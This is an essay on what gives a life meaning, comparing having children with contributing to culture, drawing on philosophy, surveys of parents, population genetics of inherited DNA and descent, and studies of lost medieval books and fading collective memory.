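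Velleman's argument concerns self-knowledge. Much of what a person knows about herself, such as her manner, temperament and style of thinking, is hard to put into words. She knows that she is "like this", in the way that people can recognise a family likeness without being able to say what it consists of. She also cannot easily observe herself from outside, because people pose in front of mirrors. Velleman thinks that parents and siblings are the closest thing to a mirror for the personality, and that the lives of her extended family show what someone of her type might make of her own. According to the paper's abstract, this self-knowledge has "irreplaceable value in the life-task of identity formation", and biological ties are therefore an important influence on meaning in life.

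Velleman concludes that it is wrong to conceive a child with sperm or eggs from an anonymous donor, because people who do so intend the child never to know some of her closest relatives. Brighouse noted in a blog post, *David Velleman on Family History* (2006), that the argument does not rest on the more mundane use of such knowledge, predicting a child's health. Velleman treats adoption differently. An adopted child already exists and needs someone to bring her up, usually because her biological parents can't or shouldn't, whereas people who use a donor create a child in order to raise her apart from a biological parent.

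This argument is about what children need, and it gives nobody a reason to have any. It is harsher on the sperm donor than Brighouse and Swift's account is. He has passed on his traits to hundreds of people and withheld the easiest means of understanding those traits. If Velleman is right, each of those people has a complaint against him, and a larger genetic legacy makes matters worse. The childless teacher loses nothing here, because she can learn about herself from her parents and any siblings as well as anyone can.

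Sally Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, replied to Velleman as the mother of two adopted children whose birth families she and her husband had made an effort to know. Velleman calls acquaintance with one's biological relatives a "basic good". Haslanger argues that many people who have never met their biological parents live well, so such acquaintance can't be necessary for a minimally good life. If it is only helpful, then failing to provide it need not be wrong, just as she does no wrong by keeping her savings, even though giving them all to a homeless man would help him.

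So she suggests reading Velleman as saying that people can have a decent life without this good, but not a fully good one. She points out that what a good life requires depends partly on where one lives. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a labourer of his time would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt. Knowing one's biological relatives may be a similar necessity, important in a society that values blood ties highly and less important elsewhere.

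Haslanger also denies that how most people form an identity shows how they should form one. At certain times most White Americans defined themselves partly by their race, but that was no reason to encourage it. She distinguishes a self, meaning the basic capacities and confidence a person needs to act, from a social identity, which places the person in a group and a story. She cites the psychologist William Cross, who found that Black children adopted by White families did no worse on measures of personal identity, such as self-esteem, than those adopted by Black families. Haslanger argues that we owe children what they need to develop a self, but that it is less clear that we owe them any particular identity.

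Velleman could point to the thousands of donor-conceived adults who have joined registries to look for their relatives. Their searching shows that the lack can matter greatly to them, but it doesn't show why, and Haslanger's comparison with the shirt would explain it too. Relatives may also be an unreliable mirror. *Our Sense of Self* (2019) examines how accurate people's ideas of themselves are when family history has shaped them. If a girl's family keep telling her that she has her grandfather's temper, she may come to see it in herself whether or not it is there. Relatives seem to be one useful source of self-knowledge among several, so Velleman seems to overstate his case when he calls them irreplaceable. Haslanger supports open adoption where it is feasible, so in practice she and Velleman disagree less about contact than about whether its absence wrongs the child.

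### What parents report

If raising children adds meaning to people's lives, parents might be expected to report more meaning than other people do. In 2025 the sociologists Ansgar Hudde and Marita Jacob published one of the largest recent comparisons, using European Social Survey answers from more than 43,000 people in thirty countries. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Children Give Life Meaning Across All European Countries*, the respondents were aged 18 to 49, and Hudde and Jacob compared those who had minor children at home with those who did not. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. To measure meaning, Hudde and Jacob used a question about how far people agreed, from 1 to 5, that the things they did were on the whole worth doing.

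*More Meaning, Less Happiness?*, a University of Cologne study by Hudde and Jacob, found that people with children at home scored higher on meaning in every country studied and at every age and level of education. The difference remained after controlling for family background and religiosity, even for mothers without a partner. But women of low socio-economic status were less satisfied with their lives if they had children, while among better-off women, and among men as a whole, parents and non-parents hardly differed in satisfaction. In the Nordic countries, parents reported both more meaning and more satisfaction.

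For *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) surveyed a convenience sample of 5,556 people in ten countries. Parents averaged 4.57 on a ten-question scale of meaning, and people without children averaged 4.09, with a standard deviation of about one point in each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the people without children scored higher than the average parent.

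After adjusting for age, sex and relationship status, Apostolou and colleagues put the gap at 0.90 points and called it small. That is hard to follow, because 0.90 would be nearly a full standard deviation on the seven-point answers they describe. Yet within single countries the gap was statistically significant only in Greece, and in several samples it was close to zero. I trust the direction of their result more than its size. After the same adjustments, they found no clear difference in happiness or life satisfaction. Parents looked happier and more satisfied with their lives before the researchers accounted for relationship status, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of children in older studies came from having a partner.

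Older parents seem to report more meaning too. In *Enduring maternal brain changes and their role in mediating motherhood's impact*, Rotondi, Allegra and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 45 to 82 in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Mothers were about six percentage points more likely than childless women to regard their lives as meaningful, and fathers were about ten points more likely than childless men. Again, parents and childless people did not differ significantly in happiness. Apostolou and colleagues found the larger gap in meaning among women, so it is unclear which sex has the larger gap.

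Earlier researchers had mostly asked about happiness and well-being, and their results conflicted. *Parenthood and Well-Being* (2016) reported that scholars had reached no consensus on parenthood's net effect. *An examination of validity and reliability of the Parental Stress Scale* summarises a review in which Katherine Nelson and colleagues advised researchers to ask when parents are happier rather than whether they are.

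These comparisons don't show how much meaning a particular person would gain by having a child, because parents are not a random sample of adults. People who already find life worthwhile may be more willing to have children. SHARE-ERIC's *Does Parenthood Impact Life Satisfaction in Older Age?* describes a 2023 study of older Europeans in which Gerrit Bauer, Martina Brandt and Thorsten Kneip found only very small differences in life satisfaction. They suggest that people who expect to benefit from children tend to have them, while people who don't expect to benefit put more into their friendships. If something similar is true of meaning, the average gap reflects how much meaning children add for people who wanted them, and someone who is childless by choice may be missing very little.

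Following the same people over time removes some of this uncertainty. In further work, still unpublished in 2025, Hudde and Jacob found that life satisfaction rises when a first child is born and soon falls again, while the sense of meaning stays higher. A stable difference in temperament between parents and non-parents can't produce that pattern. But people often have a first child when other things are going well, such as when a relationship has become secure, and those changes could also raise their sense of meaning.

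*The Wished-For Children* (Huebener and Odermatt, 2025) came closer to an experiment. It compared 722 Germans who had all had fertility treatment, some with biological children and some without. Whether treatment works is largely a matter of luck, and the two groups were similar in most other respects. Men with children were 0.56 points more satisfied with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, while for women the average difference was small and not statistically significant. The study did not measure meaning. All of its subjects had also wanted a child enough to undergo treatment, so part of the difference among men may be due to disappointment among those whose treatment failed.

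Parents also have a motive to think well of having had children. In 2011 the psychologists Richard Eibach and Steven Mock reported that parents who had just read about the cost of raising a child idealised parenthood more than parents who had also read about the financial benefits. All these surveys measure whether people feel that their lives are meaningful. Apostolou and colleagues suggest that selection would favour such a feeling, since it keeps parents at a long and tiring job on days when they don't enjoy it. That may be so, but it doesn't make the feeling an illusion, since selection presumably also explains why people fear cliffs, which are in fact dangerous.

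The surveys do not support the idea that parenthood gives life meaning because it passes on genes. Hudde and Jacob compared people with and without children at home, so a father who never sees his children would not count as a parent. Apostolou had expected, on evolutionary grounds, that parents would also be happier. In *New study suggests parenthood increases meaning in life* (Dolan, 2026), he says the main reward of parenthood is having people one loves unconditionally and who love one back. His study did not measure this.

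## How contributing to culture could give a life meaning

In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1981) suggested why both children and works seem to make a life meaningful. Every person has limits, and her life gains meaning when she connects with something valuable beyond them. A daughter, a tradition, a just cause and a truth about prime numbers are all valuable and all exist outside oneself.

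Death is one of these limits, and Nozick thought that people want to leave traces because a trace lasts beyond the life that produced it. He also wanted the trace to show something of the person who left it. He was puzzled that many academics put enormous energy into work so impersonal that their own children, reading it as adults, could never tell who had done it or why.

### Value beyond oneself

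Nozick explained the value of the outside thing by its "organic unity", the degree to which it joins many different parts into one whole, as a person does with her memories and desires or a symphony with its themes. Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, found this too narrow. Quarks are not organic unities, but knowledge of them seems important. Nozick could reply that a theory of quarks is itself a unity, because it brings a great deal of data under one principle. But then almost any result in physics or chemistry would matter more than any theory about human beings, because the data about us come from a single planet, and it is hard to believe that almost any such result matters more than Darwin's work.

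The idea that contributing to culture gives a life meaning also faced a regress, much like the one about having children so that they can have children. If a mathematician's life gets its meaning from mathematics, mathematics seems to need a meaning from something else, and only something without limits, such as God, could end the chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick later let the chain end at anything valuable for its own sake. A parent can stop the regress about children in much the same way.

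The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela holds that the meaningfulness of a life is the good it does beyond itself. His account doesn't need the idea of limits.

Metz's theory is about great meaning, the kind people see in the lives of Einstein, Mandela and Picasso. He thinks it comes from using one's reason, constructively and to a substantial degree, on the fundamental conditions of human existence, meaning those that cause or explain many others. Mandela protected people's power to make their own decisions, which affects much of how their lives go. A great novel deals with something like love or death, which shapes much of the rest of human experience. Breathing would be a poorer subject because, although everyone has to do it, it explains very little about how people live.

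*Conceptualizing great meaning in life*, a reply to Metz, objects that on this theory a person could have a highly meaningful life merely by understanding Einstein or Darwin. A student who masters relativity has received something from culture but has not yet added to it. If that student's life has less meaning than Einstein's, a good theory should explain why.

Neil Levy argues in *Downshifting and meaning in life* that only a certain kind of work can give life the highest degree of meaning. He says friendship and family add meaning too, but don't have the right structure to add the most. As Metz explains the view, the work must aim at a goal that nobody could ever reach, because people's idea of the goal changes as they get closer to it. For example, an artist of 1800 could not have described what the avant-garde of the 1920s was trying to do. Someone with a goal like this will never end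 up like Taylor's Sisyphus, with a finished temple to look at for eternity. But Metz points out that Mandela's great achievement was ending apartheid, a goal that was reached. Open-ended work may keep people from running out of things to do without making what they do any more meaningful.

### The parts of a contribution

A contribution to culture has four parts, and these philosophers give them different weights. The activity is what the person does, including the thought and effort she puts into it. The effect is the difference it makes to what other people know, can do or enjoy. Credit is other people's recognition that she did it. Reception is their understanding of the work and appreciation of what is good in it.

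A mathematician can easily have some of these without the others. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a Berlin radio engineer with no university post, published a proof of a conjecture that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1801. It says that in exactly nine of a certain family of number systems, every number breaks down into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Experts thought the proof had a serious gap, and hardly anyone accepted it when Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark soon published their own proofs. Stark then reexamined Heegner's paper and reported in 1969 that it was essentially right. Mathematicians have since developed an idea from the paper, now called Heegner points, into a tool for a very different problem.

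At his death, then, Heegner had completed the activity but had almost none of the rest. The Marquis de l'Hôpital, by contrast, has the credit for someone else's activity. Johann Bernoulli discovered L'Hôpital's rule, which calculus students learn, while the marquis was paying him for his results. William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery, published his statistical test for small samples in 1908 under the name "Student". Scientists use it every day, many without knowing who he was or why it works, so his test has had a huge effect with little credit and patchy reception.

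Metz locates great meaning mainly in the activity itself. He argues that people are much surer that rescuing thousands of Jewish children from the Warsaw Ghetto would give a life meaning than they are of the rescue's long-run consequences, so the meaning can't depend on those consequences. This is a good argument about distant effects, but the children's survival was an effect too, and a rescuer who showed the same courage and saved nobody would have achieved less.

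Martela gives more weight to the effect, and he has some experimental evidence about how it feels. In *Frank Martela on Beneficence and Meaning in Life*, an interview with ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, he describes asking students to play a game for twenty minutes. Those who knew that each correct answer would earn a small donation to the World Food Program found the game significantly more meaningful than the others did. Everyone played the same game, so the belief in an effect must have made the difference. But those students would presumably have felt the same if nobody had ever sent the money, so the result can't show whether the effect itself adds meaning.

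### An arsonist, a nurse and a lost novel

In 356 BCE, Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus. Ancient writers report that he did it to become famous, and that the Ephesians forbade anyone to mention his name. The historian Theopompus wrote it down anyway, and people still know it. A lasting name doesn't seem to be enough to give a life meaning, because if it were, Herostratus's life would have been more meaningful than the lives of nearly all the parents and poets of his century.

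Hardly anyone would accept that Herostratus's destructive act gave his life meaning, even though he has full credit for it and people understand well what he did and why. Some philosophers think that wanton destruction reduces whatever meaning a life otherwise had, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as "anti-meaning". Credit seems to add meaning only when the thing it is for was worth doing.

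Richard Taylor's later view is that only creative lives are meaningful. But a nurse on a night ward might turn a patient with dementia every two hours to prevent sores, though he won't remember her in the morning and his family will never learn her name. Taylor's view implies that this work adds no meaning to her life, because it isn't original. Metz argues against Taylor with a very similar case, Mother Teresa as people usually imagine her, changing bandages and cleaning bedpans.

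The nurse's work and its effect on the patient seem to be enough to give those nights meaning. A card from the patient's daughter would please the nurse, but it would be odd to say that the card gave the nights their meaning. If the patient dies the same week, the nurse may leave no more lasting a trace than the man who nursed his mother.

It is harder to argue that a work can give its creator's life meaning if it never reaches an audience. Suppose a novelist spends twelve years on a masterpiece, and the day after she finishes it, a fire kills her and destroys the only copy. Metz supposes that creating a masterpiece is significant in itself, apart from its long-term results, so on his view those years could have had great meaning. On Martela's view they had very little, because they did almost no good beyond her own life. In *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, Persson and Savulescu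 (2019) take a position between these, holding that people's lives have meaning if they spend them intentionally producing what has value for themselves or others. Writing the book may well have been valuable for her.

Still, novelists write for readers, even if only imagined ones. A mathematician whose proof burns has at least learned that the theorem is true, but much of what is good about a novel happens when somebody reads it. So the fire seems to have taken away a real part of what her work could have meant, though not the larger part. If the book had survived under another person's name, people would still have read it, though she would have lost the credit, and most novelists would probably consider that a smaller loss than the fire.

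### If someone else would have done it

A mathematician publishes a proof after six years of work. If she hadn't, a stranger working on the same problem would have published his own a week later. Her work therefore gave everyone the theorem a week earlier.

Taylor made this sort of comparison part of his account of meaning, praising painters, composers and writers for creating valuable things that would never have existed "but for them". By that standard, artists do far better than scientists. Alfred Russel Wallace had worked out natural selection by 1858, before Darwin published it, but nobody else would have written *Crime and Punishment* if Dostoyevsky had died in Siberia.

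As a test of meaning, this leads to a strange result. If the stranger's work cancels the meaning the theorem would have given the mathematician's life, the stranger's life doesn't gain that meaning instead, because he never gets to publish. Someone would have spent six years on a proof that added meaning to nobody's life. Being replaceable reduces the difference a person makes, but it doesn't change what they did. A woman who pulls a child out of a river has saved him, even if another bystander was about to do the same.

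Rosenthal (2025), in *Mattering That It's You*, better explains what people lose when they are replaceable. She describes Allison, whose government has drafted her into a year of service, working on an app that gathers information from applicants for subsidised housing. The work is useful and fairly interesting, but Allison follows detailed instructions, and another conscript would have produced much the same thing. Lizzie is a songwriter on a small first tour. After a show, a woman tells Lizzie that one of Lizzie's songs has become her new "break-up anthem". Another songwriter might have done just as much good, but in a different way and for different people.

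Rosenthal argues that an activity can be meaningful only if its particular value depends on central features of the person doing it, such as her ideals, personality and choices. It doesn't matter whether someone else could have done something equally valuable. By this standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem a week before a stranger does is not replaceable, unless the stranger's proof is the same as hers. For example, Baker proved Gauss's conjecture by a method quite unlike Heegner's, and readers would not have found Heegner points in his paper.

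As a strict requirement, though, this has trouble with the woman at the river, because the child's life is worth the same whoever pulls him out. Rosenthal's discussion of protesters offers an answer. Someone else could easily take one protester's place in a crowd, but her decision to be there can reflect her deepest ideals, which gives it a more limited kind of meaning. The same is true of the rescuer and the nurse. But if choosing to do something good is enough, the requirement excludes little besides forced or scripted work, and Allison's was both.

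Rosenthal also distinguishes mattering widely from mattering wholly. A film director's talent may matter to millions of people who know nothing about her patience with her small child. Her family know nearly everything about her, but they are few. Rosenthal thinks people often have to choose between these kinds of mattering, and that there may be no common scale for comparing them. Many people face this choice when they divide their time between children and work.

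Glasgow (2022) argues in *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* that importance, which he defines as high value combined with rarity relative to some comparison, adds no meaning of its own. People need valuable projects and relationships, but not exceptional ones. He agrees with Frida Kahlo, who said she hadn't the least ambition to be anybody, rather than with the baseball player Ted Williams, who said all he wanted was for people in the street to call him the greatest hitter who ever lived. If Glasgow is right, the mathematician need not worry about being first, and a rival, whether human or artificial, cannot take meaning from her life merely by making her achievement less rare.

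Glasgow is persuasive about rank but less so about value. It is hard to see why six years of work would have meant more if no one else had been close to the answer. But a proof that opens up a field does more for other people than one that closes a minor gap, and this would be true even if such proofs were common. The stranger has a better reason to feel unfairly treated, because his six years of work were as good as hers but brought him no credit and had no effect.

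### Whether a finished life can gain or lose meaning

Stark vindicated Heegner's proof four years after Heegner died. One could say Heegner's life turned out to mean more than people had thought, but it is hard to say when it came to mean more, or whether it did.

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because as long as we exist it isn't here, and once it is here we no longer exist. If so, nothing that happens after death can matter to the dead either. Heegner was dead by 1969 and couldn't benefit from the news, and nobody could then change what had happened in 1952. Joan Callahan's *On Harming the Dead* (1987) suggests why people feel otherwise. When they pity a dead man whose work has come to nothing, they are thinking of him as he was when he was alive, and what they regret is often bad for another reason, such as the loss to people who could have used the work.

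George Pitcher had proposed a solution in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He agreed that nobody can harm or benefit a corpse, but argued that a later event can make the living person better or worse off by making something true of him, without causing any change in the past. If the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Pitcher wrote, then Reagan was already the penultimate president while he was in office. On this view, Heegner's life did not improve in 1969, because it had been true of him since 1952 that mathematicians would one day accept his proof.

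Derek Parfit described an exile who had tried hard to bring his children up well and could get no news of them. If their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made, he has failed at one of the things he most wanted to do, although he will never know. Someone who accepts this will find it hard to explain why the exile would not also have failed if he had died before their lives went badly.

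The same reasoning applies to causes that succeed late. Susan B. Anthony campaigned for women's right to vote for about half a century and died in 1906, fourteen years before the Nineteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution secured that right. Suppose she had lived until 1920 but had been too ill to understand the news. Most people would still count the amendment as part of what her life achieved. In both cases she never learns of it, and it isn't clear why the date of her death should make a difference.

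Posthumous meaning is easier to defend than posthumous harm. A harm has to be bad for someone, so the objection that no one is there to be harmed has real force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats well-being as the state of a living organism but doesn't restrict meaning in this way. Meaning seems to depend partly on what a person's actions amounted to, and later events can change that even within a lifetime. In one of the entry's examples, someone takes an axe from a madman, apparently protecting innocent people, but the madman then gets out a machine gun and does more harm than he would have done with the axe. We would revise our view of the rescue in the same way if the rescuer had died in between.

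A person's activity ends at death, but its effect, credit and reception can all still grow. Some apparent gains are only discoveries. Van Gogh's paintings were as good in 1890 as they are now, and Heegner's proof was essentially sound when he published it, so later admirers were partly recognizing what was already true. Heegner points are a better example of a gain, since mathematicians began using them only after he died.

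Most of the meaning of Anthony's life must have come from what had happened by the time she died. Her friends could see in 1906 that she had led a very meaningful life, and they would have been right even if the amendment had failed. If later events counted for a great deal, nobody could say even now how meaningful her life was, because the effects of the amendment are still unfolding. Aristotle reached a similar compromise about happiness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought it would be absurd for a dead man to switch between happy and wretched as his descendants' luck changed, but strange if their luck made no difference to him. He concluded that it does affect the dead, but too slightly to make a happy life unhappy.

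Finished lives can lose meaning too. The Roman architect Vitruvius names Chersiphron of Knossos and his son Metagenes as the builders of the temple that Herostratus burned. They had been dead for well over a century by then. The fire ended everything the temple might still have done, though it couldn't undo the use worshippers had already made of it. The Ephesians later built a larger temple on the same site because they still worshipped Artemis and needed somewhere to do it.

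## How much of a person genes and culture carry forward, and for how long

Diotima thought that works outlive children, citing Homer and Solon. We can now make a better comparison using genetics and the statistics of lost books, but the answer depends on what a person hopes will last. The chemistry teacher's line of descent, her DNA, the text of her book and the memory of her name will probably last very different lengths of time, with her line of descent likely to last longest even though it carries the least of her.

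### How DNA thins out

A child gets half of her DNA from each parent and about a quarter from each grandparent. The expected share from any one ancestor halves with each generation, so after ten generations, or about three hundred years, it is 1/1,024, or roughly 0.1%.

Few tenth-generation descendants have a share close to this average, because DNA passes down in large blocks. Apart from the sex chromosomes, people have 22 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from each parent. When the body makes an egg or sperm, the two chromosomes in each pair exchange stretches of DNA, a process called recombination, and one mixed chromosome from each pair goes into the egg or sperm. Only about 33 exchanges happen, on average, each time a parent passes on a genome. The stretches are therefore long, and a child inherits either all or none of a stretch unless an exchange cuts it.

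The population geneticist Graham Coop worked out the consequences in two blog posts, *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013) and *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). He considered the DNA that a person gets from her mother. Going back k generations, it comes in about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks, because it starts as 22 chromosomes and each further generation adds about 33 cuts. In that generation she has 2^(k − 1) ancestors on her mother's side, if nobody appears twice in the family tree. The expected number of blocks from any one of them is therefore:

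(22 + 33(k − 1)) / 2^(k − 1)

The number of blocks grows by 33 each generation while the number of ancestors doubles, so the ancestors soon outnumber the blocks. Nine generations back, 286 blocks come from 256 ancestors, slightly more than one each. Ten generations back, 319 blocks come from 512 ancestors, or about 0.62 each.

Coop then assumed that the number of blocks from one ancestor follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events. If the average is m, the chance of getting none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. With an average of 0.62, that chance is about 54%. The same formulas give these figures for other generations:

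| Generations on | Average share of genome | Expected blocks | Chance of no DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22 | almost zero |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.6 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 2.0 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.62 | 54% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.19 | 83% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 97% |

The approximation agreed well with simulations that Coop built from real data on how parents pass on DNA. Agranat-Tamir et al. (2024) later used it to count the genetic ancestors of people in mixed populations. Most of a person's distant ancestors have left no DNA in her genome, as Coop wrote in *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017).

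These figures leave out the sex chromosomes and the small amount of DNA in the mitochondria, which passes from mothers to their children. The teacher's mitochondrial DNA will pass almost unchanged from mother to daughter for as long as that line lasts, but she shares it with her own mother and siblings, so it is hardly distinctive of her. The blocks aren't very distinctive either, because any two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in a thousand. Most of a block from the teacher would be the same if it had come from one of her neighbours.

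Her DNA can be missing from one descendant and still be present in others. If she and all her descendants have two children each, and no cousins marry, she will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Each will have 1/1,024 of her genome on average, so together they will have the equivalent of one whole genome. But many will have copies of the same stretches, while other stretches will be gone. The losses begin with her two children, who each have a one-in-two chance of missing any given stretch, so on average a quarter of her DNA is in neither child.

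### How descent spreads

A line of descent usually either ends early or spreads to everyone. The statistician Joseph Chang showed this in 1999 for a simple model in which the population stays the same size and each person's two parents are random members of the previous generation. People in the model have two children on average, and in a large population the number follows a Poisson distribution.

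Let q be the chance that a person's line eventually dies out. If she has n children, all n of their lines must die out, which has a chance of q^n. Averaging over the possible numbers of children gives:

q = e^(−2) × (1 + 2q + (2q)²/2! + (2q)³/3! + …) = e^(2(q − 1))

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, about 0.203 and 1. The chance that the line ends at once because she has no children is e^(−2), or 13.5%. Substituting this into the right-hand side gives the chance that the line ends within two generations, 17.7%. Repeating the step gives 19.3%, then 19.9%, and the figures level off at 20.3%, so 0.203 is the right solution. About 20% of people therefore end up with no descendants, and two-thirds of them never had a child. The teacher has two children, so her chance of losing both lines is 0.203², or about 4%.

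Lines of descent that survive roughly double each generation until they include the whole population. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, gives the example of a million people who choose partners at random. They would share an ancestor about twenty generations back, because twenty doublings make about a million. Chang also proved that about 1.77 times as far back, or some thirty-five generations in this example, everyone is an ancestor of either the whole later population or nobody in it.

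A surname that passes only from father to son is much less likely to last. In a steady population a man has one son on average, so the equation becomes q = e^(q − 1), and its only solution is 1. Every such line eventually dies out, about 84% of them within ten generations. The ancestral line that Fan Xuanzi took pride in was therefore rare, although it is common to have living descendants after many centuries.

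Chang's estimate that 20% of people leave no lasting line of descendants is too low if it covers everyone ever born. In *Tracing very long-term kinship networks using SOCSIM*, Murphy simulated several centuries of births and deaths and found that about three-quarters of the people born in the past had no descendants, mainly because they died before they could have children. The 80% who do leave a lasting line are better understood as a share of those who reach adulthood. Like Chang, Murphy found that people end up as ancestors of everyone or of no one, in this case after about 500 years in populations of around 4,000.

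People don't choose partners at random from the whole world, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built models in which people mostly have children with others from their own region and few move far away. According to *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006), their detailed model dated the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today to about 55 CE. In the same model, each person alive in about 2000 BCE was an ancestor of either everyone living today or no one living today. With very cautious assumptions about migration, these dates moved back to 1415 BCE and 5353 BCE.

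The weakest point in these dates is the assumed rate of migration. A single fully isolated group would push the dates back to before its isolation began. Hawks considers Tasmania the strongest candidate for such a group, because rising seas cut it off some 12,000 years ago. But colonists arrived in the nineteenth century, and within a century all the remaining descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians also had British or other ancestors. Hawks thinks the model included too little migration for most of the world, because ancient DNA has since revealed more movement between continents than anyone could show in 2004.

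If the teacher's line survives, she will probably become an ancestor of everyone within a few thousand years. So will most of the other parents in her town. But they won't necessarily contribute equally to everyone's ancestry. According to *Why we look different despite having identical ancestors*, a present-day Norwegian has the same ancient ancestors as everyone else but gets most of his ancestry from those who lived in northern Europe.

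### Ancestors of everyone who leave no DNA

A person can even be an ancestor of the whole population without having passed any DNA to anyone in it. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, call such people "super-ghosts". Their line typically begins very thin, perhaps with a single descendant in each generation for about ten generations. By then the only living descendant may well have none of the ancestor's DNA, but still has about an 80% chance of becoming an ancestor of everyone. If that happens, the super-ghost is everyone's ancestor too.

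Super-ghosts, ancestors of everyone alive whose DNA survives in no one, are rare. Gravel and Steel simulated populations of up to 4,000 people and tracked every stretch of DNA. In a large population of constant size, only about 0.5% of people were super-ghosts after 100 generations, and about 1.4% after 1,000. So after 100 generations, or about three thousand years, nearly everyone who is an ancestor of the whole population still has some DNA in somebody, although most descendants carry none of that ancestor's DNA. An early drop in population makes super-ghosts more common.

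Eventually, at each point in the genome, one ancestor's copy replaces all the others by chance. The genome has a limited number of points, so in a large enough population, almost no one's DNA would survive. Gravel and Steel stress that this process is extremely slow, and that migration and changes in population size make forecasts for real people unreliable.

### How many works survive

A parent passes on only half of their genes to each child, but a scribe or printer reproduces a book's whole text. One surviving copy can therefore preserve everything the author wrote, though the work is lost if all the copies disappear.

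In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated how many works of medieval heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances about King Arthur, have been lost in six European languages. Medieval library catalogues list some lost books, but few catalogues exist and they often omit the cheaper volumes. The researchers instead used a method from ecology. An ecologist who surveys a forest will miss some species, and can estimate how many from the number she saw only once or twice. Kestemont and colleagues treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting.

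If a survey finds many species only once and few twice, it has probably missed many others. The Chao1 estimator puts the number missed at a minimum of about a²/2b, where a is the number seen once and b the number seen twice. The same formula can estimate how many written works have been lost, with works treated as species and manuscripts as sightings. Of 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts, 326 appear in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two, which gives 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372 lost works. The original total was therefore around 1,170, of which 68% survive. An extension of the method put the original number of manuscripts at around 40,600, of which only 9% survive.

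Because Chao1 gives a minimum, the true losses may be greater. The figure for manuscripts is still credible, since historians had estimated about 7% from old catalogues. Some of the missing books burned in libraries, and people cut up others for their parchment. Bookbinders used strips of it to strengthen spines, and part of one Norse manuscript stiffened a bishop's mitre.

The survival rate is much higher for works than for manuscripts because a work survives if any one of its copies does. If each copy had an independent 9% chance of surviving, a work with ten copies would have had a 61% chance. The average was about 35 copies per work, and if every work had had that many, 96% would have survived. The actual rate is much lower because a few popular works had a large share of the copies and many others had hardly any. Kestemont and colleagues identify this unevenness as a cause of loss that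 historians had overlooked. They estimate that 81% of the Irish works survive, compared with only 54% of the French and 39% of the English. Copies were spread more evenly among the Irish works.

These rates can't be applied directly to the teacher's history of the mills. Even a small printing produces more copies than most romances ever had, and a national library may keep one. But the study covers only medieval works that somebody thought worth writing out by hand, not stories that people only told aloud. Survival also doesn't guarantee many readers or credit for the author. *Beowulf* survives in one manuscript, and nobody knows who composed it.

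### How attention fades

People usually stop paying attention to a work long before the last copy is gone. Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, studied this using citations of scientific papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and Wikipedia biographies. They found that attention falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. As *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) gives their formula, attention after t years is:

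C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt)

One of the two terms shrinks fast and the other slowly. Candia and colleagues explained the difference using the scholar Jan Assmann's distinction between communicative memory, which lives in everyday conversation, and cultural memory, which depends on texts, monuments and ceremonies. In the model behind the formula, set out in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), all attention starts in communicative memory. Each year people forget some of it, at a rate p, and transfer some of it to cultural memory, at a rate r. They forget what is in cultural memory at a slower rate, q (unrelated to the q in Chang's model). The fast rate α is then p + r, and the slow rate β is q.

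With invented rates of 0.15 a year for p, 0.05 for r and 0.01 for q, 34% of the original attention remains after ten years, 16% after fifty and about 10% after a century. Nearly everything that remains by then survives because someone wrote it down, taught it or put up a plaque.

Candia and colleagues estimated that biographies stay in communicative memory longest, for 20 to 30 years, and music for the shortest time, about 5.6 years. These are averages for things that had already attracted measurable attention. Most people have no Wikipedia article, and their families may remember them for longer than the public remembers a minor celebrity. Assmann thought communicative memory reaches back about 80 to 100 years, as far as the stories that old people heard from their grandparents. The teacher's great-grandchildren may know that she taught chemistry, but their children probably won't unless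 they come across her book.

### Influence without a name

In 1557 the Welsh physician Robert Recorde grew tired of writing "is equal to" and used a pair of parallel lines instead. Almost everyone who has been to school now uses his equals sign, but few have heard of him or cite him. By Candia and colleagues' measures, the sign would have almost no influence. The sociologist Robert Merton described the same pattern in science, where researchers stop citing a discovery once it has become common knowledge. A fall in citations can therefore mean either that people have forgotten an idea or that they have absorbed it completely.

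Historians can at least trace Recorde's influence, because his book survives and they can date the equals sign. The pupil who explains chemical bonds in his teacher's words has left no such record, and he has probably mixed her explanation with a textbook's and some improvements of his own. Geneticists can trace a block of DNA because the body copies it almost letter for letter, but people paraphrase explanations, so after ten retellings it would be hard to say whether the explanation was still hers, even with a recording of every lesson. And if another teacher would have explained bonds to the pupil equally well, it is unclear how much of his later success is due to her.

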